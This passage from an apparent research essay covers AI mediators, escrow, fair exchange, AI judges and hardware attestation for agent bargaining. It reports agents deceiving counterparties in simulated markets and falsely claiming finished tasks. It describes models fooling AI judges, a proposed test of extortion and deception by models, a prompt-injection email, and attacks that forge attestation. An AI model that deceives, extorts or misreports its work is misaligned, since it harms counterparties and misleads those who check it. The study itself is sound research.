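In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of the proposed mediator designs made it a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate and then cooperate. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game. GPT-4o's proposals often failed in both of these games, Qwen's often failed in the traveller's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's often failed in the public goods game.

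Bad proposals did limited harm because the players needed only one good design. In every game except the public goods game, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time. The larger problem was that GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant choice but still randomised to "stay unpredictable", which only loses points in these games.

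The choice is harder in the traveller's dilemma, where no mediator of this kind can make delegating weakly dominant. Suppose the mediator names 5 if both players delegate and 2 if only one does. If the other player names 5 without delegating, a player that delegates gets 4, but it could have got 6 by naming 4 itself. Delegating is therefore best only if the player expects the other to delegate too. An informed mediator, which could see the other player's number, could make delegating weakly dominant by always choosing the best reply to a player that did not delegate, which in this example is 4.

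These results apply to one form of mediation. Tewolde stresses that the benchmark compares particular implementations, and that mediation's success may depend on letting the models propose designs and vote on them. The games are also small, and the prompts give every payoff exactly, so the models had no payoffs to hide or estimate. They could also assume that the mediator would follow its rule. The researchers suspect that the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it appears so often in training data. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and may make fewer mistakes, but they may also be better at exploiting other agents' mistakes.

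### Mediators that learn alongside the agents

An earlier paper, *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator and the agents at the same time. Each agent aimed only to increase its own reward, and had an extra action that let the mediator choose its move. The mediator was a neural network that learned how to act for every possible group of delegating agents.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator only had to maximise the total reward of the agents that delegated to it, and both agents learned to delegate about 96% of the time. In the three-player public goods game, this "naive" mediator let one agent free-ride. The "constrained" mediator that solved this problem had to meet two conditions.

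1. An agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
2. An agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by delegating.

A second network estimates V_in, what an agent would get by delegating, and V_out, what it would get by staying out. Each condition has a weight λ, which training adjusts by

log λ ← log λ − α(V_in − V_out),

where α sets the size of each adjustment. The weight grows while staying out is better and shrinks while delegating is better. A higher weight on the first condition makes the mediator give more importance to the reward of the agent it is acting for. A higher weight on the second makes it treat the reward of an agent that stays out as a cost.

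The first condition matters most when the parties are unequal. The researchers tested this by giving the second agent in a prisoner's dilemma an extra action, Sacrifice, which gives the first agent a payoff of 5 and the second nothing.

| | Column defects | Column cooperates | Column sacrifices |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row defects** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 5, 0 |
| **Row cooperates** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 5, 0 |

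Sacrifice produces the highest total payoff, so the naive mediator learned to choose it for Column. Column then stopped delegating, and both agents went back to defecting, with a payoff of 1 each. The constrained mediator learned to choose mutual cooperation about 60% of the time and Sacrifice about 40%. Both agents delegated in more than 98% of cases, and their average payoffs work out to about 3.2 for Row and 1.2 for Column.

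Both gained on average, but Row got most of the benefit. The mediator maximises the total, so it gives Column only enough to make delegating worthwhile. An equal mixture of cooperation and Sacrifice would raise the total further, but Column would average exactly 1 and gain nothing. Whenever the mediator chooses Sacrifice, Column gets 0, which is less than it would get without a mediator. As in the lottery over computing jobs, this is a Pareto improvement only before the draw.

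Agents may also have to accept a loss now for a gain later. In another experiment, two agents played two rounds. Mutual defection gave both of them 0 in each round. Mutual cooperation gave the first agent −1 and the second agent 4 in the opening round, then 2 each in the next. When the agents could delegate one round at a time, the first agent almost never delegated in the opening round. When they had to delegate both rounds or neither, it delegated 99% of the time, because cooperating in both rounds gave it 1 overall. A mediator that tested each round for a Pareto improvement would have refused the opening round and lost part of the gain, so it would do better to test the agreement as a whole.

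The effect was also large in a ten-round public goods game with three agents. The constrained mediator achieved 48% of the maximum reward when agents could leave after any round, and 99% when they delegated for the whole game. But a party that delegates for longer has less chance to leave if the mediator starts treating it badly.

The researchers kept their games simple so that they could calculate the best policies and check what the mediator had learned. Training also required knowing every agent's rewards and observations. Firms and states may not reveal these, and a mediator trained on false reports could learn a policy that leaves an honest party worse off.

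### Mediating the choice of agent

Before a negotiation, a firm has to decide which AI agent to send. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that this choice needs mediation too. The choice is itself a game, because how well one firm's agent does depends on which agent the other firm deploys.

In one example, Row and Column each choose either a strong, expensive model or a cheap one to negotiate a contract. Column can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which improves Column's bargaining position. Row does best with the cheap model, and Column does best with the cheap model and the tool, whatever the other chooses.

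| | Row | Column | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap models, Column uses the tool (equilibrium)** | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| **Cheap models, no tool** | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |
| **Strong models, no tool** | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |

Their mediator is a platform that bans the tool. Both firms then choose cheap models, and their combined payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but Column's payoff falls from 3.90 to 3.85. Because of this small loss, a mediator that carries out only Pareto improvements could not impose the ban unless Row also paid Column between 0.05 and 0.72, which would leave both firms better off.

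The outcome in the third row of the table needs no payment, because both firms do better there than in the equilibrium. Both would have a reason to let a mediator choose their models if it returned to the equilibrium whenever either firm stayed out, although Row would gain only 0.01.

In this work, "mediator" also includes a platform that imposes a ban on every firm, even one that would rather stay out. If the ban hurts Column, Column can't protect itself by refusing to delegate. A mandatory mediator therefore needs to give each party a stronger guarantee than a voluntary mediator does.

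Madmon and Tennenholtz also test their approach on existing data from language models that bargained by making alternating offers. Two people, Alice and Bob, each choose one of 13 models, and their payoffs are the averages those models earned across many bargaining settings. Without mediation, the only equilibrium is for Alice to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Bob to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives Alice about 0.047 and Bob about 0.026.

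The first intervention allows only Gemini models and raises total welfare by about 11%. The platform also has to exclude one old Gemini model, because allowing it creates a second equilibrium that is worse than having no mediator.

The second intervention recommends a pair of models, drawn at random from a carefully chosen distribution, and offers vouchers to users who follow the recommendation. It raises total welfare by about 30%. The vouchers cost the platform about 10% of the original total, so the improvement is about 20% after subtracting their full cost.

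Both interventions aim for the highest total and don't guarantee either person a minimum. Madmon and Tennenholtz mention a Pareto requirement as something designers could add. For the vouchers, this would be simple. If p_ij is the probability of recommending model i to Alice and model j to Bob, and A_ij and B_ij are their payoffs, the program would need two more constraints,

Σ p_ij A_ij ≥ 0.047 and Σ p_ij B_ij ≥ 0.026,

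where the sums run over every pair of models. The platform could always meet them by recommending the original equilibrium and offering no vouchers. It might have to give up some of the 30% gain, but neither person would lose on average.

### Threats and deception

None of these three studies tests coercion. *CoopEval* has no threats or deceptive messages, and all its games have an outcome that is better for everyone than the equilibrium. The sacrifice game has unequal parties, but neither can attack the other to force it to delegate. The work on choosing agents examines inefficient choices but not hostile ones.

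The two conditions for the constrained mediator would allow extortion. In the Extortion game, suppose the mediator chooses Peace and Pay if both parties delegate, which gives Column a payoff of 1. If only Row delegates, the mediator attacks on Row's behalf a quarter of the time. If Column stays out and keeps its resources, it then expects 3 − 8/4 = 1, the same as it would get by delegating. Row has no reason to leave either, since it gets 6 by delegating and at most 3 by staying out.

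This mediator meets both conditions and achieves the highest total, but like the Punishing Mediator, it leaves Column worse off than in the base game. The conditions don't rule this out because they compare delegating only with staying out, and the mediator can make staying out worse. In the public goods game, it did so only by contributing less often, which seems harmless, but the same training could teach it to attack in a game that allows attacks.

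The language-model benchmark would need few changes to test this. Suppose A0 means Peace for Row and Pay for Column, while A1 means Attack for Row and Keep for Column. Row could propose a mediator that plays A1 for a lone delegator and A0 if both delegate. This is the Punishing Mediator described earlier, in the format the models already use.

Column could vote against it, but if each party approves only its own proposal, the vote is a tie and Row's mediator wins half the time. When it does, Column has to decide whether to delegate, knowing that Row will gain by delegating if Column does. Researchers could measure how often models in Row's position propose such a mediator, and how often models in Column's position delegate to it.

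A benchmark would have to report each party's payoff separately. Peace and Pay gives an average of 3.5 per party, compared with 3 for Peace and Keep, so reporting only averages would count successful extortion as better cooperation. A further version could let Row send a threat before the vote, or lie about how much an attack would reduce its own payoff. It could also use a mediator that refuses coerced terms, which would show whether Row's model stops making threats or looks for a way around the rule.

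Tewolde is studying whether stronger agents can use these mechanisms to exploit weaker ones, and how well the mechanisms hold up against deceptive opponents. One of his related experiments suggests that deception could be a serious problem. Language models cooperated more when they received a score indicating that the other agent tended to make similar decisions, and it made little difference whether the score was arbitrary or came from a meaningful test. Models that rely on an arbitrary score may also rely on a false claim about what a mediator will do.

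## Escrow: carrying out the agreement

In the dataset swap, the mediator controlled both transfers, so it could carry out the agreement as soon as both parties delegated. But many agreements depend on something a mediator can't do, such as writing software or shipping a product, so a party can accept the terms and then fail to perform them.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in simulated second-hand markets with 100 AI agents each. Under ordinary instructions, all five tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer. In 15.4% of the deals these models made as sellers, both sides confirmed the sale even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. The figure rose to 33.4% when the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders. The platform didn't reserve an item when its seller accepted an offer. An escrow agent that took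 custody of the item first would have prevented the double promises.

### Why going first is risky

Suppose Column's agent agrees to buy a dataset from Row's agent for 10. The data is worth 16 to Column, and Row loses 4 because a rival will have it, so each gains 6 from the sale. If Column pays first and Row sends nothing, Row gains 10 and Column loses 10. If Row sends the data first and Column doesn't pay, Column gains 16 and Row loses 4.

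Payment systems for AI agents have had both problems. Under x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for web requests as they make them, the buyer's payment normally goes through before the result arrives. *A402* (2026) points out that a seller can keep the money and withhold the result. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reproduced the opposite failure in another x402 payment mode, where a server checked a signed voucher and delivered the service, but the buyer's balance turned out to be too low to cover it.

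Sending everything in small pieces doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the agents follow a fixed script of messages. At the start neither has the other's item in usable form, and at the end both do. Each message adds only to what its recipient has, so one message must be the first to complete an item. The recipient of that message can then stop, leaving the sender without the item they were owed.

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi proved in 1980 that no such script lets two parties sign a contract fairly without a third party. In 1999, Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner reached the same conclusion for exchanges of goods. They showed that a fair protocol without a third party would also let computers reach agreement when messages can arrive arbitrarily late and a machine may crash, which was already known to be impossible. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even with guaranteed delivery times,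 fair exchange needs some process that everyone trusts in advance.

*Two Party Fair Exchange* (Dalton, Thomas and Cheung, 2023) challenges the general belief that a third party is necessary, but any way around the argument above has to drop one of its assumptions. One known approach is only approximately fair. The agents swap secret keys one bit at a time, so whoever stops early is only one bit ahead, and both can try to guess the rest. But this takes many messages and assumes that both agents have similar computing power. It is poorly suited to trade between a small firm's agent and a large laboratory's, because an agent with 1,000 times the computing power could guess about ten more bits in the same time, and so could gain by stopping early.

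### Calling the third party only when something goes wrong

The simplest solution is for a third party to collect both items and then forward them, as Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe. But the third party has to handle every exchange and may see everything the parties trade. In 1997, Asokan, Schunter and Waidner proposed optimistic protocols, in which the third party acts only if someone cheats or their system crashes. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (1997), Asokan, Shoup and Waidner developed a version for digital signatures, such as those on electronic cheques. A sale of data could use the same idea.

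1. Column sends Row a locked payment order. Row can't cash it, but can verify that the third party could unlock it.
2. Row sends the data.
3. Column sends an ordinary payment order, and the exchange is complete.
4. If Column doesn't pay, Row takes the locked order and proof of delivery to the third party, which unlocks the payment.

Column gains nothing by refusing to pay, so the third party should rarely have to act. But Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage*, prove that in any fair and timely protocol of this kind, a party that delays calling the third party gives its opponent an advantage. After step 1, for example, while Column waits, Row can decide whether the sale happens and might use the time to look for a higher bid. A short deadline limits this advantage but doesn't remove it.

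### The escrow cycle

Ordinary escrow involves the third party from the start. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, describes a version for AI agents. A client hires a provider, and an evaluator decides whether the work is acceptable.

1. The client describes the job, names the evaluator and sets a deadline.
2. The parties agree on a price, and the client deposits it in the contract. From then on, the client can't withdraw the money on its own.
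3. The provider submits a reference to the finished work, such as a digital fingerprint of a file.
4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work.
5. Acceptance releases the money to the provider, minus any fees. Rejection refunds the client.
6. If the deadline passes without a verdict, anyone can trigger a refund.

In this version, the escrow agent holds only the money. In the dataset sale, the agent should also hold the data and let the evaluator inspect it before Column can. The table shows each party's gain or loss compared with its position before the deal.

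| | Row | Column |
|---|---|---|
| **Data passes the check, and escrow releases both deposits** | 6 | 6 |
| **Data fails the check, and both deposits go back** | 0 | 0 |
| **Row never delivers, and the deadline passes** | 0 | 0 |
| **Escrow holds only the money, Column already has the data, and the evaluator rejects it** | −4 | 16 |

A refund puts Row and Column back where they started if escrow holds both items, but if it holds only the money, a wrongful rejection gives Column free data. Column also gets free data if the evaluator doesn't respond by the deadline, because the refund then applies even if Row has submitted the work. The draft also allows the client to be its own evaluator, which would let Column read the data and then reject it, so Row should refuse those terms.

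The draft's reference code is less strict than its text. The text requires the client to state the price it expects when it makes the deposit. The code omits this safeguard, so a provider could raise the price just before the deposit, up to the amount the client had authorised. The code also lets an administrator set fees as high as 100% of the payment, and it applies the fees in force when the evaluator accepts the work.

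Some of this is already in use. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Virtuals, a platform for creating and trading AI agents, runs a similar cycle of negotiation, escrow, evaluation and settlement. The standard's proposers had cited more than $3 million in transactions between agents on that platform without escrow or verification, though the figure is unaudited. AgentLux has published the escrow contract it uses for services, which follows the draft. OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced a payment protocol with escrow, but Mao and colleagues found that its documents still described escrow as forthcoming.

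ERC-8183 has no appeals, and Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily. They suggest using reputation or staked money for valuable jobs. The reputation system they recommend currently offers weak protection. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied it on three blockchains and found that 59–91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts.

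### What a refund can't restore

A refund works for money and for data that nobody has read. Once Column's agent has read a secret, returning the file doesn't make the agent forget it. If Row writes software to order at a cost of 4, and the evaluator rejects it, Row has lost 4 even if it gets every copy back. Column may also have missed a deadline or turned down another seller while its money was in escrow.

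The deposit may also cover only part of what the client has at stake. In one of ERC-8183's examples, a client hires an agent to convert one currency into another. Suppose the fee is 1 and the client wants to convert 100. The contract holds the fee but passes the 100 to the agent at the start. If the agent disappears, the client gets back only the fee. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes keeping the fee in escrow and handling the capital separately, through an underwriter that charges a premium and can require the agent to lock up collateral before it receives the client's capital.

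For irreversible acts, it is better to check each step before it happens. In Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi's *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent has to supply a mathematical proof that an action respects the contract before software called the Airlock will carry it out. The Airlock only has to check the proof, which is much easier than finding one.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The agent can commit at most 2,000 euros and can send the family's passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email contains instructions to send the passport elsewhere, there is no valid proof that the action is allowed, so the Airlock blocks it. The agency receives 300 euros from escrow once the agent proves that it has made the bookings and that the consulate has issued the visa. If the consulate refuses the visa, the family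 gets the 300 euros back but may still owe for hotels that don't allow cancellation.

### When a model judges the work

A program can check whether a payment arrived, whether a file has the promised number of rows, or whether software passes agreed tests, but it can't easily decide whether a report is thorough. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests having an AI judge read the output and the contract, then return a verdict that the program acts on. Ciliberto and colleagues' travel contract uses a model to rate hotels. The parties choose the model and its prompt when they sign, and the system records each rating so that the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better one. This makes the judgement consistent, though it may still be wrong.

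*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) gives some idea of how often such judges are wrong. Three models judged software fixes from 35 coding agents by reading each problem and its proposed fix, without running the code. Li then compared their verdicts with test results. The table gives the median error rates and applies them to Row's sale of software for 10, assuming that good work costs Row 4 and bad work costs nothing.

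| Judge | Accepts bad work | Rejects good work | Row's expected profit from good work | Row's expected profit from bad work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 65.7% | 9.6% | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 66.0% | 13.1% | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 40.0% | 22.2% | 3.8 | 4.0 |

With any of these judges, Row would earn more by cheating. In general, if the judge accepts bad work with probability a and rejects good work with probability r, honesty pays better only if

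P(1 − a − r) > c,

where P is the price and c is the cost of doing the work properly.

The bad fixes in Li's study came from agents that were trying to succeed. Judges would probably catch careless work more easily, but they might miss more work that was designed to fool them. The judges also accepted bad fixes from the more capable half of the agents 21–26 percentage points more often than bad fixes from the other half. So we can't assume that escrow will get safer as sellers become more capable.

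Judges seem to rely too much on how finished the work looks. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when they hadn't. Judges tended to believe confident closing messages. Even with the full task specification, none scored above 0.65 at telling false claims from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that even answers containing only punctuation could fool GPT-4o as a judge up to 35% of the time.

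Models do better when they can consult evidence that the party being judged didn't write. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) tested models on real disputes from Polymarket, a prediction market, and found that models with access to public information closely matched the final rulings. In Advani's data, false claims made up 45–47% of failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the customer could check the result independently. An escrow agent should therefore run the software or query the database whenever it can, and use the model to judge only what those checks can't settle.

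Turning the whole contract into tests moves the problem to whoever writes them. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asked a model whether formal specifications matched plain descriptions of programming problems. The model's error rates were much lower than those for unexecuted code, but it still accepted 49 of 191 faulty specifications, about a quarter, and rejected 26 of 336 good ones.

Asking several models could catch more bad work, but may also reject more good work. A developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread tested an evaluator that polled three models. Two approved the work, but the evaluator rejected it because the third didn't.

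Another remedy is for Row to deposit a bond, D, that it loses if the judge rejects its work. The condition for honesty then becomes

(P + D)(1 − a − r) > c.

With GPT-6 Sol as the judge and a bond of 10, Row can expect to gain about 1.6 from good work and lose 2 from bad work. The contract also has to specify who gets a forfeited bond. If Column gets it, Column has a reason to get good work rejected. Destroying the bond removes that incentive, but an escrow agent that can destroy deposits can also help someone make a threat.

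### Deposits that make threats credible

In the Extortion game, Row could use a deposit to make its empty threat credible. Suppose Row deposits 2 with an escrow agent and instructs it to return the money if Column pays or if Row attacks, and to burn it otherwise. If Column keeps its resources, Row gets 2 by attacking and 3 − 2 = 1 by staying peaceful. Row would therefore attack, so Column does better by paying. Row then gets 6 and recovers its deposit. Any deposit larger than 1 would work, provided the escrow agent can tell whether Row has attacked.

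Forbidding the agent to burn money doesn't prevent this threat, because losing 2 to a stranger commits Row just as firmly as burning it. ERC-8183, for example, sends deposits only to the provider, to fees or back to the client. Row could still make the threat by depositing 2 as the client and naming as provider any stranger willing to collect it. The evaluator can be a program, so Row could have it reject the job and refund the deposit if Column pays or Row attacks, and otherwise accept the job and send the money to the stranger.

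A better rule makes a deposit binding only when everyone whose actions affect its release has agreed to the terms, and lets its owner withdraw it until then. If Column refuses to sign, Row can take back its 2 and has no reason to attack. Row might try to get around this rule by making the release depend only on its own attack and on money arriving in its own account. So the escrow agent should also refuse any deposit that its owner would lose by not harming someone. Row's bond for good work passes both tests, because Column has agreed to it and Row loses it only if the judge rejects the work.

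These rules don't help if the harm comes before the deposit. Suppose Row has already encrypted Column's files and offers to put the key in escrow in return for payment. Column may well sign, but if the sale falls through, each side gets its deposit back and Column's files are still locked. A refund returns the parties to where they stood when they made their deposits, which may not be a fair baseline. The escrow agent therefore has to apply the test for coerced terms before accepting either deposit. Even then, Row may be able to write its own contract on a public blockchain, where anyone can send money to an address that nobody controls.

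## Why parties would trust the mediator

Row and Column must each believe four separate things about a mediator before they let it set a price or run their programs. Evidence for one of these beliefs may not support the others.

| What a party must believe | Evidence it could demand | What would remain in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **The mediator follows its announced rule** | The program's code, and proof that this code is running | Whether the proof itself is genuine |
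| **It keeps secrets** | A list of everything the program can store or send, and hardware that hides its memory from the operator | What the result reveals |
| **It judges competently** | Error rates on cases with known answers, including some with dishonest parties | Whether real cases resemble the test cases |
| **It favours no one** | Results when testers swap the parties' names and roles, and a list of who pays the operator | Biases that are small or appear only in rare cases |

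A long list of satisfied clients is weak evidence for any of these, because a mediator can cheat in ways that leave every client satisfied.

### Cheating that no party can detect

In the earlier sale of computing time, the time is worth 0.3 to Row and 0.7 to Column, and the mediator sets the price halfway between the values they report. If both are honest, the price should be 0.5. But a mediator that talks to each privately could charge Column 0.65, pay Row 0.35 and keep the 0.3 difference. Column would assume that Row had reported 0.6, and Row would assume that Column had reported 0.4. Both still gain, so the sale would pass a Pareto test despite the theft, and neither party would veto it.

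In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) study when an operator can break the rules without being detected. What a party sees has an "innocent explanation" if it could have seen the same thing from an honest operator dealing with different people. A deviation from the rules is safe if everything each party sees has an innocent explanation. A procedure is credible if no safe deviation leaves the operator better off than following the rules.

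In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder does best by bidding honestly whatever the others do. But the auction isn't credible, because if someone bids $100, the auctioneer can invent a rival bid of $99 and charge the winner that amount. In a first-price auction, winners pay their own bids, so the auctioneer can't raise the price this way, but bidders have to guess how far below their true value to bid. An ascending auction avoids both problems, since an auctioneer who invents bids risks losing the buyer, but it takes many rounds. Akbarpour and Li prove that, in the standard setting they study, no revenue-maximising auction can at once be credible, finish in one round of sealed bids, and make honest bidding the best strategy regardless of the other bids.

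The mediator in our sale could announce one price to both parties, which would stop it from pocketing the difference, but it could still favour one of them. If values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, both Row and Column could explain any price from 0.35 to 0.65 without assuming bias, so a mediator that secretly preferred Row could choose 0.65.

Publicly announcing a price of 0.5 before anyone reports anything would remove that freedom too. Row and Column would only have to say yes or no. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the fixed price achieves 75% of the possible gains from trade, compared with about 84% under the best rule that relies on the parties' reports. Losing 9 percentage points seems reasonable in exchange for a procedure that everyone can check, at least for simple sales.

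Credibility also depends on what the operator stands to gain, so parties need to know this as well as the rules. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that even the best first-price auction stops being credible if the seller running it has private information about her own costs.

The parties could also check the mediator by exchanging sealed copies of their reports beforehand and opening them afterwards. But each would then learn the other's value, which many parties use a mediator to avoid. To check the mediator without revealing their reports to each other, they need evidence about the program that reads them.

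### Attestation, step by step

Suppose two AI laboratories would each delay a risky training run if the other did the same. Neither wants to reveal how far along it is or how long a delay it would accept. A language model could read both positions in confidence and report only whether a deal is possible and on what terms. But the labs won't send it anything if whoever runs the computer can read their messages or replace the model.

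A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner, in principle, can't read or change. Attestation is signed evidence, rooted in the hardware, of which program is running there.

1. They agree on the model's weights, its instructions and the program around it, including what the program may output. Each lab computes a hash of the whole package, which is a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single bit.
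2. An operator loads the package into the protected environment, and the hardware computes its own hash of what it has loaded.
3. Each lab sends a fresh random number. The hardware returns a signed report containing the hash, the random number and a public key that the program has just created.
4. Each lab checks that the signature traces back to the chip maker and that the hash matches its own. It also checks the random number, which shows that the report isn't a copy of an old one.
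5. Each lab encrypts its position with the public key, so that only the program can read it.
6. The program runs the model, sends both labs the result and shuts down without storing anything else.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same kind of check to an AI system that assesses grant applications. The hardware normally measures only what it loads at launch, so if the weights arrive later, the program has to check their hash itself and reject any that don't match.

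Large models run mostly on graphics chips, which need protection too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics chip each supply a signed report, and the graphics chip releases its encryption keys only after the whole chain passes verification. Speed shouldn't be a serious obstacle, since *πCreds* (2026) reports that many language-model workloads slow down very little under this protection.

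### What attestation leaves open

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) identifies the main limit of attestation, which is that it proves "code identity, not benignity". The labs can confirm that the agreed weights are running, but they can't tell from billions of weights how the model will treat each side in a dispute. Even for the ordinary code around the model, a matching hash is reassuring only if somebody has audited the source and can rebuild exactly the same package from it.

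Attestation also doesn't stop the result from revealing secrets. Suppose lab A knows that lab B would accept a delay of some length between 0 and 12 months. If A can keep submitting different positions, each answer of "deal" or "no deal" halves the range, and five answers narrow it to about 11 days. The program could limit each lab to one attempt, but an operator could erase its record of earlier attempts by restarting it from scratch. The labs need a counter that survives restarts and that neither of them controls.

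The labs also have to trust the chip maker and the company that houses the machines. If the maker signed false reports or lost control of its signing keys, any program could be made to look like the agreed one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that makers have favoured speed over resistance to physical attack, so customers depend on cloud providers to guard the hardware.

Researchers have broken this kind of protection repeatedly. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail, a three-minute attack that defeated the latest protections from all three major chip makers. The attacker had to control the operating system and attach a small device to the computer's memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that used another small device to make protected computers read out-of-date data, and that could forge attestation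 reports on Intel machines. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device costs less than $200 and that no simple software patch can fix the weakness. Intel and AMD replied that their protections were never meant to withstand attackers with physical access.

That reply does little to reassure the labs, because the operator they worry about has physical access. Some attacks don't require physical access. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack that can forge attestation reports on AMD machines.

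Data can also reach the wrong machine when the hardware is sound. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar, who found that a client could verify a genuine machine and then send its data to a compromised one. His team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected real systems, including one that Meta uses for WhatsApp.

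The labs could run the mediator on two machines from different makers, in different buildings, and accept only a result that both produce. Suppose each machine has an independent 10% chance of being under an attacker's control. The attacker would need both machines to fake an agreed result, which could happen only 1% of the time, but could read the labs' secrets 19% of the time, because either machine is enough. The labs therefore have to choose between one well-guarded machine, which is better for secrecy, and two, which are better for correctness. Two machines may also produce different results without any attack, since small rounding differences between chips can change what a language model writes.

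For a $10,000 contract, attestation is probably good enough, because an attack would take more effort than the secrets are worth. I wouldn't claim the same for an agreement between states, whose intelligence services can afford much more than a $200 device.

### Testing a model for bias

Attestation is more useful when the parties have tested the model beforehand, because it can show that the weights they tested are the ones now running. Testers could write disputes in which both sides have equally strong cases and see how often the model favours Row. If it does so 55% of the time, they need about 780 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5% significance level. If it does so 51% of the time, they need about 19,600. A model can work through thousands of invented disputes, which no human arbitrator could do, but the parties would have to repeat the tests after any update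 to the weights.

Confident closing messages and bad work from capable agents tended to fool the AI judges that Li and Advani tested in separate studies. Neither study involved two parties in a dispute, but a mediator with the same weaknesses would favour the party with the better-written submissions, often the richer one. Testers should therefore swap the quality of the writing between the parties, as well as the names, while keeping the facts the same.

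DiGiovanni suggests putting strong norms of impartiality in a model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave and that others can audit. The parties could then learn what the developer intended, but they would still need tests to find out whether training had achieved it.

### Giving the mediator less to decide

A Pareto test takes only a few lines of code that compare each party's payoff with its baseline. The parties could read that code themselves and limit the AI to proposing terms. If the payoffs and baseline are right, a bad proposal could then make them miss a better deal but couldn't leave them worse off.

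The AI could still favour one side, since any price between 0.3 and 0.7 passes the test in the computing-time sale. A second public rule could require the AI to choose the proposal with the highest product of gains, including proposals from Row and Column. If the AI proposed 0.65, where the product is 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.0175, Column could win by proposing 0.5, where it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Such a rule doesn't work for every task. To refuse coerced terms, the mediator has to judge what Row would have done if nobody could pay, and no short formula can determine that.

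Giving each party a veto protects it from losses it can recognise but also blocks some good deals. If each party wrongly rejects a good deal 5% of the time, two parties lose about 10% of their good deals and ten parties lose about 40%. A veto also doesn't protect a party that consents because it faces a threat.

The parties could instead choose the mediator together. Each might nominate a model, and the program would forward only terms that both models endorsed. Row would then need to worry less about bias in Column's nominee, but the two models might block deals that either would have approved alone.

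### Replacing the mediator with cryptography

Sometimes the parties can do without a mediator. In Chicken, where each side can dare or swerve, a mediator could toss a coin and advise one side to dare and the other to swerve, but the two sides could also toss the coin themselves. Either way, each side would expect a payoff of 3, and neither would want to depart from the result.

1. Row picks 0 or 1 at random and sends it in a cryptographic envelope, which Column can't open and Row can't alter.
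2. Column picks 0 or 1 and announces it.
3. Row opens the envelope. If the numbers match, Row dares and Column swerves. If they differ, Column dares and Row swerves.

Neither side can bias the toss, but Row learns the result first and might refuse to open the envelope when it has lost. Suppose they agree that Column will dare if Row refuses. Row's best response is then to swerve, which gives it 1, the same as losing the toss, so it gains nothing by refusing. Daring is also Column's best response if it expects Row to swerve.

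In 2000, the cryptographers Yevgeniy Dodis, Shai Halevi and Tal Rabin showed how two players could replace an adviser in this way for correlated equilibria more generally. Their protocol deters cheating by having the victim hold the cheater to its security level. In some games that punishment also hurts the victim, much as attacking hurts Row in the Extortion game, so a cheater might reasonably expect the victim not to carry it out.

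Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, in *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, require that no player ever faces such an empty threat, given what players can feasibly compute. They don't require subgame perfection, because it demands the best possible move at every point, which may be to guess the secret that the cryptography hides. Their version of the protocol meets their standard if the advice is a mixture of Nash equilibria and no other such mixture would give both players more. The coin toss in Chicken meets both conditions. The paper leaves games with more than two players to future work, partly because players might collude.

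These protocols replace only an adviser, so they can't help in the prisoner's dilemma, where Row and Column would still need a way to bind their actions.

Secure multi-party computation can do another part of the mediator's job. The parties exchange scrambled pieces of their private data and calculate with the pieces, so that only the final answer is readable. Row and Column could use it to check whether their sealed bids overlap without showing them to anyone. It works well for short calculations like this, but running a large language model this way takes far more computation and communication than running it on attested hardware. The parties may do best to let their own AI agents work out what to bid and use cryptography only to compare the bids.

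### Whether a mediator has to be neutral

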